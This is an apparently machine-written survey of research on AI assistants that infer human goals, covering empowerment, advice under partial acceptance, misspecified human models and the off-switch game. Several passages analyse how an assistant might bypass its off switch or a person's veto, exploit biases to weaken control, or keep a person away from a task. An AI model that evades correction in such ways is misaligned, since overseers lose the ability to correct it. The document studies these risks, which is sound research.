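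Tests with simulated pilots allow a rough comparison with an oracle. A software pilot that could see the landing site landed 58.2% of the time. When it took a wrong action 30% of the time, its success rate fell to 11.6%. An assistant trained with the empowerment bonus raised that rate to 30.7%, closing 41% of the gap between 11.6% and 58.2%. An assistant trained without the bonus lowered it to 8.5%.

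### Useful influence

Being able to reach many states is of little use if the person doesn't want most of them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measured *effective empowerment*, the influence of the actions the person really takes:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

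Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, $a_t^H$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $s^+$ is a randomly chosen later state. Suppose a person can go left or right at a junction to reach different rooms. Du and colleagues' measure is 1 bit however often the person uses each route. Effective empowerment is 1 bit if they choose each route half the time, but 0.47 bits if they go left 90% of the time.

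Myers and colleagues prove a link between this measure and reward. If the person follows the softmax rule with consistency $\beta$ and the discount factor is close enough to 1, then

$$\text{average reward} \;\geq\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R)}$$

This gives a minimum reward, but the most empowering assistant doesn't necessarily earn the most. The average is also taken over reward functions spread evenly across all possible states, whereas real goals are far more selective. For example, someone building a house would rarely be as happy with a random pile of blocks.

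They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with a simulated person who imitated real players.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment earned the highest reward in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak competitor. Compared with random actions, it did slightly better in the first kitchen, no better in the second and much worse in the third. The results show that the method works in a fairly complex game, but not that it would beat a good reward learner such as AssistanceZero.

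Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who choose to have a child, which leaves them fewer options for holidays. On a day trip, booking a boat tour rules out other plans, so an assistant designed only to keep options open might delay the booking, even for someone who loves ships.

### Finishing the obvious parts

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to a language model that suggests code. Their assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. To prepare the training examples, they took programs and kept the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and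 0.3. The example ends after the third piece, because the first three have a joint probability of 0.81 and adding the fourth would lower it to 0.24.

The assistant's score works much like discounted reward. A correct program is worth 1, multiplied by 0.999 once for every 10 tokens (pieces of text) the programmer reads and once for every 2 they write. A correct program that took 500 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores $0.999^{150} \approx 0.86$, and a wrong program scores 0. With a simulated programmer, an assistant trained this way averaged 0.150, compared with 0.057 for the best alternative based on the same model.

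In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an ordinary model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Participants accepted a larger share of this assistant's suggestions and deleted less of what they had accepted. They also worked on the problem without an assistant, but Ellis and colleagues don't report how well participants did on their own, so the study can't show whether either assistant was better than none.

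The approach resembles the autocomplete-style assistant in the building game, which saved only five of 245 actions. Programs contain a lot of routine text that anyone would write the same way, but an assistant that takes only obvious steps helps much less when the next step depends on what a particular person wants.

### Letting a language model write the list

A language model can also keep the weighted list short by proposing only plausible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to goals that people express in words and revise as they talk. For example, someone shopping for cake ingredients might decide on a vanilla cake for 12 and later rule out dairy. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. Each set's score is the share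 of its comparisons that it wins, so three wins and one loss give 0.75. In tests on shopping, household and coding tasks, this method tracked people's wishes better than relying on the conversation alone.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained a small language model to infer goals from a person's actions. The model lists $N$ possible goals $m_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, and training rewards it with the score

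$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log\big(P(\text{actions} \mid m_i)\, P(m_i)\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum favours plausible goals that explain what the person did. The second favours spreading probability over several goals. For any given list of goals, the score is highest when the probabilities match those from Bayes' rule. The model can therefore learn from behaviour without being given the true goals.

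Twelve people did chores in a simulated home, such as setting a table, while a helper fetched things for them. The helper used a specially trained language model to guess their goals, and it made them 19.7% faster than they were alone. With the same model before that training, they were only 2.6% faster. With Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model with no special training, they were 23.4% faster, which wasn't significantly different from the 19.7% result. In a simpler grid world, however, Gemini's guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and saved no time.

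Considering several goals at once helped here too. With a simulated person, the trained model gave a gain of 19.1%, which fell to 10.3% when it could name only one goal at a time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a helper that did the chores by itself.

### Person alone, model alone, and both together

Some studies of language models do test people alone, models alone and the two together. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) had 45 programmers solve tasks with and without an AI assistant and gave similar tasks to models working alone. The models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the programmers alone 18.89%, and the programmers with the assistant 31.11%.

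Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to produce this pattern. They kept a type of task only if one widely used model solved at most 5% of the examples and each of several leading models solved at most 10%, and they added tedious work to slow down unassisted people. The study shows that a pair can do better than either member on such tasks, but not how common such tasks are. Models have improved a lot since then, so many of these tasks may no longer need a person.

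*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with AI than alone. They gained even when the model was weaker than the typical person, and even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. This fits De Peuter and Kaski's account of advice, in which a person can at best ignore a bad suggestion. A conversation can still help when the model is wrong, because the person can question the answer and use the parts that are right.

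In these studies people can say what they want, so the model has less to infer than De Peuter and Kaski's assistant did. The model alone isn't an oracle, because it may misunderstand the task or lack the skill to finish it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, removed most of these difficulties by giving models a maze with a known target. Three of the four models could solve at least 98% of the mazes alone. When they shared a maze with a person whose route was shorter, about 80% of the time they began by asking the person to move. They rarely did so when the person's route wasn't shorter. The people were four of the researchers, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary users.

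## When does an assistant leave a person worse off than no help?

An assistant can do harm even when it knows the reward function and every move it suggests is part of the best plan. The person may follow the plan into a risky situation and then go back to their own habits. An assistant that has to infer the reward can also do harm by misreading the person, for instance by treating a beginner's experiments as slips.

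### Following good advice halfway

Dieckow and Murena show the problem in a task with only two decisions. At the first, going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5, and going right leads to the second decision. There, going left gives a reward of -1 and going right gives 1. The best plan is to go right twice, for a return of 1. An inexperienced person goes left at the first decision and earns 0.5. They would choose at random if they reached the second.

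Suppose the assistant suggests going right both times. The person accepts each suggestion with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise does what they would have done alone. At the second decision, they accept with probability $\alpha$ and earn 1. If they don't accept, their random choice is worth 0 on average, so reaching this decision is worth $\alpha$. They reach it with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise take the 0.5, so their expected return is

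$$V(\alpha) = (1-\alpha) \times 0.5 + \alpha \times \alpha = \frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

This is more than 0.5 only if $\alpha^2 > \alpha/2$, which means $\alpha$ must be above 0.5. The return is lowest at $\alpha = 0.25$, where the slope, $2\alpha - 1/2$, is zero and the return is 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.4375.

| Chance of accepting a suggestion | Return if the assistant suggests the best plan | Return if the assistant plans for this person |
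|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person who follows a quarter of the assistant's advice earns an eighth less than they would have alone, while ignoring all of it loses them nothing. An assistant that plans around how the person actually behaves avoids this loss. When $\alpha$ is below 0.5, it suggests going left at the first decision, because it predicts that the person would get lost after going right.

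The harm occurs only if the person accepts suggestions regardless of their merits. In De Peuter and Kaski's two-stage human model, people compare each suggestion with their own choice. This comparison would protect them here if they could foresee how badly they would handle the second decision.

Dieckow and Murena tested the same idea in a grid world, where the person earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 0.01 with each step. The person takes detours because some landmarks attract them and others repel them. In the first experiment, the assistant knew these tendencies. Across 20 random sets of tendencies, planning around the person's behavior gave higher and steadier returns than suggesting the best route, especially when the person rarely accepted suggestions.

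The zero-shot assistant has to infer both the person's tendencies and $\alpha$ during the task. On a map with strongly repellent areas, it did significantly better than best-route suggestions when $\alpha$ was 0.3 or less, and it matched an oracle assistant. In another experiment, the person's willingness to accept advice decayed exponentially and the assistant could stay silent. The assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical moments.

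Overestimating acceptance is the most damaging mistake in these tests, and the two-decision task also shows how it can make help harmful. If the assistant estimates $\alpha$ at 0.75 when it is really 0.25, it suggests the best plan and the person earns 0.4375, less than they would alone. If it estimates $\alpha$ at 0.25 when it is really 0.75, it suggests going left and the person earns 0.5 instead of 0.6875. The second mistake loses more reward in this example, but it leaves the person no worse off than they were alone.

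### How large can the loss be?

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) prove in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that, for any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, suggesting the best plan can lower the person's reward by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the task.

The proof uses an example that fits a doctor with a new treatment. The doctor's usual treatment leads to a good state worth 1 per period from then on. The new treatment adds a one-off benefit of 0.1 and leads to the same good state, but only with the right follow-up. The doctor isn't used to the new treatment and, left alone, would choose a follow-up that leads to a state worth −1 per period.

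With a discount factor of 0.99, a doctor who gives the usual treatment earns 98.0 and one who follows all the advice earns 98.1. A doctor who follows each suggestion with probability 0.9 earns only 80.5, and one who follows half of them earns 49.1. The advice helps only if the doctor follows more than 99.95% of it. As the discount factor approaches 1, the bad state does more harm, and the loss from following only part of the advice grows without limit.

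Losses are smaller in ordinary tasks. In a simulated maintenance problem, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compared suggestions taken from the best plan with suggestions that allow for refusals. Ignoring refusals reduced the return by up to 13.3% if the manager's habit was never to repair the machine, but by at most 4.0% if the manager already repaired it after a breakdown. In a drug-dosing problem, the loss was up to 6.5% for a doctor who always chose the low dose and almost nothing for one who always chose the high dose. These losses are relative to the best possible advice, so the manager or doctor may still have been better off than with no help.

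Refusals don't change which advice is best if each decision doesn't affect the next situation, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients. The danger arises when one decision does affect the next situation, particularly if the person can't undo it. Planning a day trip is fairly safe in this respect, because a planner who regrets adding a sight can drop it.

An assistant that knows $\alpha$ and the person's usual behaviour can guarantee not to lower their expected return. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that an assistant that doesn't know the exact value of $\alpha$ can plan for the lowest value it considers possible, and the guarantee will hold for every higher value. In the two-decision task, an assistant that knows only that $\alpha$ is at least 0.3 would suggest going left, and the person would earn 0.5 whatever the true value of $\alpha$.

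Low acceptance is common in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, and the overrides reduced profitability by 5.8%. They also describe a study at Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends box sizes to packers. Changing the recommendations that packers were likely to overrule cut refusals by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

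Some of those refusals were sensible. The algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so packers could sometimes use a smaller box. The merchants' overrides also raised profits on products whose sales were growing. When advice is imperfect, a person who follows only some of it can do better than someone who gets no advice or someone who follows all of it. This matters for assistants that are still inferring the reward, because much of their early advice will be imperfect.

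### People who are still finding out what they like

So far the person's tastes have been fixed. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies problems in which the person is still learning, such as getting to know four cafés, each with an unknown chance of a good visit. In each round the person names a café, the assistant decides where they go, and the person finds out whether the visit was good. The assistant sees only which cafés the person names.

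Each of the paper's simulations lasted 50 rounds, and each café's probability of a good visit was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knew the best café from the start would average 40 good visits. The table shows how many good visits the assistant added or removed when it had the correct model of how the person learns, and when it modeled the person as an expert who knows the best café but occasionally picks another by mistake.

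| How the person chooses | Assistant models the learning | Assistant assumes a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best café so far, with a random choice 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a good visit, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours cafés that might turn out well, with random noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

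An assistant that assumed the person was a noisy expert left them worse off than no help in four cases out of five. A likely reason is that the assistant mistakes exploration for error. If someone usually visits the first café they enjoyed and occasionally tries another, the assistant sends them back to the usual one, so they never discover that the new one is better. The paper proves that the pair can settle on a worse café for good if the person always names the café with the best record so far and the assistant always picks the one they have named most often.

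An assistant that assumed the person was a noisy expert also estimated three of the five learners' rewards less accurately after watching five choices than before it had seen any.

The near-optimal learner lost a little even with the correct model, because the trained assistant was itself imperfect and had almost nothing to add.

People who do better alone don't necessarily do better with help. Someone who switches cafés after every bad visit does poorly alone, because they will abandon even an excellent café. But an assistant can tell from whether they switch exactly how the last visit went, so it can count the results and choose the next café itself. This help roughly halved the person's regret, to 3.5 good visits lost, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. In theory, a perfect assistant could match the best possible learner this way.

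Across a range of strategies, the more a person's choices revealed about which café was best, the lower their regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82). A person who explores in a sensible but random way can be harder to help than one who follows a crude rule.

An assistant can help a person even when its model of how they learn is wrong. An assistant trained to help the first learner in the table improved the results of all four imperfect learners. One trained with the near-optimal learner helped only one of them and hurt the other three. It may be safer to assume that people learn in a simple way than that they learn well, though the paper tested this only with simulated people.

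*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) adds that an assistant can start with a correct estimate of a person's beliefs and still go wrong later, because those beliefs change as the person learns from outcomes and the estimate goes out of date.

### Is it a taste or a habit?

The walker in Dieckow and Murena's grid world avoids certain landmarks. They count the resulting detours as mistakes, because they score only whether the walker reaches the target and in how many steps. If the walker disliked those places, going around them would be the right choice. An assistant that infers the reward has to decide whether the detours are mistakes or preferences, but theirs didn't have to because it was given the reward function.

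Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine their reward function. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The assistant observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

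Suppose a person always chooses castles over markets. Two explanations fit equally well:

- They prefer castles and choose what they like most.
- They prefer markets and choose what they like least.

An assistant that believed the second explanation would fill the trip with markets. Watching the person in more situations wouldn't help it tell the two explanations apart, because they predict the same choice every time. Without further assumptions, the assistant also can't protect itself by choosing a cautious plan, because every plan has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

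When explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because reversing both the sign of the rewards and the direction of the choice adds almost no complexity. They also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than some absurd ones, such as a person with no preferences who follows a fixed list of responses. This claim is weaker, because they offer it as a conjecture and most of their evidence shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, which doesn't prove that a simpler one exists.

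An assistant therefore needs assumptions that it can't learn from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) proposes some plausible ones. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, since someone could choose what they like least in all of them. The second assumption, that people are fairly good at getting what they want, rules that out. Alternatively, the assistant could learn a person's biases by watching them in tasks where it knows the reward, then use what it has learned in new tasks.

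These assumptions exclude the absurd cases but leave some ordinary ones. The shop owner who overproduces, for example, could be fairly competent whether the cause is optimism or a dislike of losing customers. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. An assistant that tried to explain the missed deadline as a taste for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

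The paper tested its assumptions by training a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans. This sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The paper recommends combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

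### When biases help the assistant

A bias that the assistant understands can make a person's reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four reward functions, which differed in how much weight they put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer who knew how the driver planned learned only about 0.006 of the 2 bits needed to identify the reward function. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged normally otherwise. From this driver, the observer learned about 1 bit, equivalent to ruling out two of the four reward functions.

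Random slips can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose one person prefers castles to markets by 1 unit and another by 3. If they always choose the better option, both choose castles every time. Under the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, the first chooses castles 73% of the time and the second 95%, so how often they slip shows how strong their preferences are. Chan and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward and softmax behaviour reveals it completely.

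The advantage depends on having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues made the observer treat biased people as if they only made random errors, its estimate of their reward could be worse than its prior. In one of their grid worlds, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer that assumes the person sees both concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would steer the person away from what they want, and so do worse than one that had learned nothing about them.

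But the model doesn't have to be exact. Observers that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed noise. Similarly, in De Peuter and Kaski's tests with fixed biases, assistants with wrong assumptions about the shop owner's optimism still improved on the unassisted score.

### How wrong can the human model be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in an assistant's model of a person can cause a large error in the reward it infers. They prove this for continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose reward the assistant gets badly wrong. This person's behaviour has to differ from the model at exactly the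 actions the assistant happened to observe, so such cases should be rare.

Their second result is more encouraging. It assumes *log-concavity*, which roughly means that raising the reward for something a person already prefers never makes them choose it less. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making the chocolate better won't send them back to vanilla. Under this assumption,

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward parameters} \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c} \times D_{KL}$$

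Here $c$ measures how sharply the probability of the person's choices depends on their reward. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's true behaviour, averaged over the situations the person visits. If the person chooses the castle 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.026. If a better model predicts 75%, the divergence falls to 0.007, and the bound on the error falls by almost three quarters.

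Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the human model didn't lead to large errors in the reward, both in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, including with demonstrations from real people. But their bound covers the reward parameters, not the quality of the help, and they point out that in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large loss.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies mistakes about which options the person was choosing from. If someone buys peanuts because the shop has nothing else, a robot that assumes the shop was fully stocked will infer that they love peanuts. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot becomes confident in the opposite reward. The anchoring bias can lead to this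 kind of mistake because it keeps some trip planners from considering distant sights.

Knowing something about the person's reward in advance may not protect an assistant from errors in its model of their behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the analysis of how such errors affect the inferred reward stays largely the same when the learner has this prior knowledge.

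Another way to improve the human model is to train it on recordings of real people. In the building game, *AssistanceZero* found that a model trained to imitate real players predicted their actions better when it had a memory of earlier moves than when it had only the current state. Most human models in this field, including De Peuter and Kaski's, have no such memory, so they can't represent someone who is tired or halfway through a plan. A model with memory can also infer which type of player it is modelling.

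### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Even if an assistant improves on the person's unassisted result, the machine might have done better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, therefore compares human-AI teams with either the human or the AI alone, whichever does better. Dieckow and Murena cite it alongside other studies as evidence that such teams often do worse than individuals, particularly in decision-making tasks.

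Assistance improved results in some shared-control experiments but not in others. In De Peuter and Kaski's shop experiment, the advised owner earned more than the owner or the machine alone. The best combination of person and model in the SAPS study also did better than either alone. In the Assistron study, however, people completed slightly more of the job with the joystick alone than with the assistant's help.

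The gains reported in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* are relative to people alone, so they don't show whether a person using a model does better than the model alone. If the model alone would score 30 points higher than the person alone, and the person gains 20 points by using it, the person still scores 10 points below the model.

The comparison is most demanding when the machine can find the task's correct answer by itself, since a person who overrules it can then only make things worse. But an assistant that has to infer a person's reward can rely only on its prior when that person is absent. The prior was enough to beat the unassisted owner in the shop, but it would be of little use in the building game.

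## When should the assistant act, advise or hand back control?

Whether an assistant should act, advise or leave a step to the person depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how reliably the person would spot the mistake, and how much of a burden it would be for them to check. A small model measures all three on one scale. Suppose the assistant is considering a change that would help the person by 4 points with probability 0.6 and harm them by 5 with probability 0.4. Making no change is worth 0.

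If the assistant acts directly, the average result is

$$0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 5 = 2.4 - 2.0 = 0.4$$

If the assistant suggests the change to someone who always judges correctly, they accept when it would help and refuse when it would harm. Advice is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, minus a penalty $c$ for taking up their attention. Advising is better than acting when $c$ is below 2.

Real people make mistakes. If they judge correctly with probability $q$, they accept a helpful change with probability $q$ and a harmful one with probability $1-q$, so advice is worth

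$$2.4q - 2.0(1-q) - c = 4.4q - 2 - c$$

With free attention, this is more than 0.4 when $q$ is above 2.4/4.4, or about 0.55. Acting is worth 0.4 in every row of the table below.

| Chance of judging correctly | Value of advice, free attention | Value of advice, attention costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

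$q$ measures how well a person judges suggestions, not how often they accept them. Someone who accepts half of all suggestions regardless of merit, as in Dieckow and Murena's human model, is no more likely to reject a bad suggestion than a good one, so advising them is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2.

Now suppose that, left alone, the person would make a change worth 1. Handing back control is then worth 1, which is better than acting. But a person who judges perfectly and also hears the suggestion takes the better change, which is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 on average. With accuracy $q$, the value is $4.2q - 1.4$, so the suggestion is worth making only if $q$ is above about 0.57. Handing back control without advice therefore suits people who have good ideas of their own but are easily misled by suggestions.

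### The value of a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice for a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can bypass the person and act, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

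If the person always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting. Compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, waiting gains the smaller of the expected benefit from good outcomes and the expected harm from bad ones. With the figures above, these are 2.4 and 2.0, so the veto is worth 2.0. If the possible harm were 7 instead of 5, acting would be worth −0.4 and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Waiting would then gain 2.4, because the person could approve a change that the robot would otherwise have abandoned.

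The robot benefits from waiting because the person's decision depends on whether the change is good. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.2.

The veto is worth less as the robot becomes surer of itself. For a robot whose belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

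Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the belief, $\mathbb{E}[\pi']$ measures how sharply the person's chance of letting the robot proceed rises with the value of the action, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. If the belief is a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the example ($\mu = 0.4$, $\sigma \approx 4.4$) and the person judges perfectly, waiting gains about 1.57. Halving $\sigma$ reduces the gain to 0.69, and at $\sigma = 0.4$ it is only 0.03.

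### When the person errs

If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot may do better to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They prove that a robot certain about the reward has reason to wait for the person's decision only if the person never makes mistakes.

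A refusal should also change the assistant's decision only when $q$ is above the threshold of 0.55. If $q$ is 0.52, a refused change still has about a 58% chance of being helpful and is worth 0.23 on average, so an assistant that only maximised the person's expected reward would make it anyway. The assistant's uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough to protect the veto of someone with poor judgement, and a rule against overriding refusals is needed.

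What people do when they aren't being rational also matters. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch game to the probability that the assistant's action is the better one and the probability that the person acts rationally. If an irrational person chooses at random, someone who is rational only 10% of the time still picks the better option 55% of the time ($q = 0.55$), which is just enough to make advice worthwhile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that an irrational person always picks the worse option, so they would have to be rational 55% of the time to reach the same $q$. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call that assumption unrealistic. They model people who find it hard to tell similar options apart, and so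 mostly err when little is at stake.

Benavoli and colleagues add that people can look less rational than they are. Someone who has to choose between two options they can't rank, such as a cheap trip and an interesting one, may answer differently on different days. An assistant that treats these reversals as errors will underestimate $q$ and may stop asking.

The assistant can't measure $q$ by watching the person, because behaviour alone doesn't separate their reward from their mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the designer therefore has to build in the assumption that the person's decisions are informative.

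### When the assistant is overconfident

Suppose the person judges correctly 90% of the time. Acting looks better than advising once the assistant believes the change has more than about a 92% chance of helping. If the assistant wrongly puts the chance at 95%, it acts and earns 0.4 on average, instead of the 1.96 it would have earned by advising.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if communication carries any penalty, however small, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never errs. It expects the person's answer to match what it already believes, so asking has no expected benefit to offset the penalty. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy preferences. The version that kept only a single best estimate of the person's reward never deferred, while three versions that represented uncertainty, exactly or approximately, sometimes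 did.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making the assistant as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

Uncertainty also doesn't help if the assistant fails to account for the mistake it has made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes games in which an assistant has a 10% chance of pursuing the wrong reward function and doesn't know that this is possible. In one of these games, the person's expected reward is negative whatever they do. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, the assistant had the right list of goals, but a person still couldn't correct it if it started with too much confidence in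 the wrong one.

Another limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is that the person is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the assistant could read the person's old messages and learn for certain whether a change would help. That would be worth 2.4, while asking someone who is right 90% of the time would be worth 1.96, so the assistant would gain by avoiding the veto, reading the messages and deciding for itself.

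### Effort, and answers that the assistant can reuse

Asking takes about the same amount of a person's attention whether a decision is large or small, but a veto is worth less when the stakes are lower. If a change could help by only 0.4 or harm by 0.5, a perfect veto would be worth 0.2, so asking would be a mistake if the attention it took were worth 0.3. An assistant should therefore take many small steps without asking and save its questions for large ones. The same reasoning explains why automation did best in the shop when the owner made few decisions. Asking may be less of a burden than it seems, because some people in the robot-arm studies preferred to keep control even when it meant more work.

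An answer is worth more if the assistant can reuse it. Suppose the same kind of change will come up ten times, with the same effect each time, and the assistant never sees the reward. If it always acts, it earns an average total of 4. If it asks a perfect judge once and follows the answer every time, it earns an average total of 24, minus the penalty for asking. Asking is worthwhile if that penalty is below 20, compared with 2 for a single decision. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the limit for ten decisions is 11.2.

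Asking also takes time, so when time is short an assistant might act on what it knows instead. It should then account for the later decisions that will be worse because of what it doesn't know, most of which De Peuter and Kaski's short searches left out.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. In the example, when $q$ is below 0.55, the assistant would act whatever the person answered, so asking once only takes up the person's attention. Asking several times could still help if the person's mistakes are independent.

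### Keeping the veto or working around a bias

A person who refuses changes out of habit will veto good ones as well as bad ones. Suppose that with probability $b$ the person has a bias that makes them reject this change whatever it is worth, and that otherwise they judge it perfectly. Advice is then worth $2.4(1-b)$, not counting the attention it takes. Acting is better only if $b$ is above 5/6 (about 83%), so merely suspecting a bias isn't enough to justify it.

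In the day-trip task, the assistant's ability to act directly helped mainly by getting around the planner's anchoring bias. But acting directly does harm if the assistant mistakes a preference for a bias, for example when a planner refuses distant sights because walking hurts. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant could use an accurate human model to exploit people's biases and weaken their control.

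If the person can undo a change easily, the assistant can act and still leave them a veto. Suppose they leave helpful changes alone and remove harmful ones with probability $q$, before any harm is done. Acting is then worth $2.4 - 2(1-q)$, or 2.2 at $q = 0.9$, compared with 1.96 for advice. Acting could also avoid the anchoring bias, which stops planners from adding distant sights but not from dropping them, so a planner who would never have added the aquarium might still keep it.

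None of this works for a non-refundable ticket. If the person can't reverse a step, they have to be able to stop it beforehand.

### What the choice costs to compute

An assistant that can both advise and act has more options to compare. In De Peuter and Kaski's shop experiment, allowing both roughly doubled the processor time without raising the owner's earnings.

Modelling the owner's biases took much less computation. The advice-only assistant used about 10% more processor time when it inferred the owner's optimism or pessimism than when it assumed neither, and it earned 10 points more. On the trip, inferring the anchoring bias took no extra time. Most of the computation therefore goes into simulating people's responses, which the assistant has to do whether or not it infers their biases.

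A designer can also do the computing earlier, as in *AssistanceZero*. This suits tasks that many people share, such as building houses, but is harder to justify for a problem that comes up once.

### Paying the assistant for its own work

An assistant rewarded only for its own contribution may act when it should leave the task to the person. Suppose a person would place the next block of a house correctly 95% of the time and the assistant 80% of the time, with 1 point for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one. The person would average 0.9 points and the assistant 0.6. An assistant that shares the person's reward therefore leaves the block to them. If it is rewarded only for its own blocks, it places the block, because it gets nothing for leaving it, and the pair loses 0.3 points on average. It would gain even more by keeping the person away from the site, because it could then place every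 block itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues warned of this danger when they tried such a reward to reduce noise in training. The change also helped very little on its own. The assistant's share of the house rose from 2.2% to 3.5%, and the simulated person took 200 actions with or without it.

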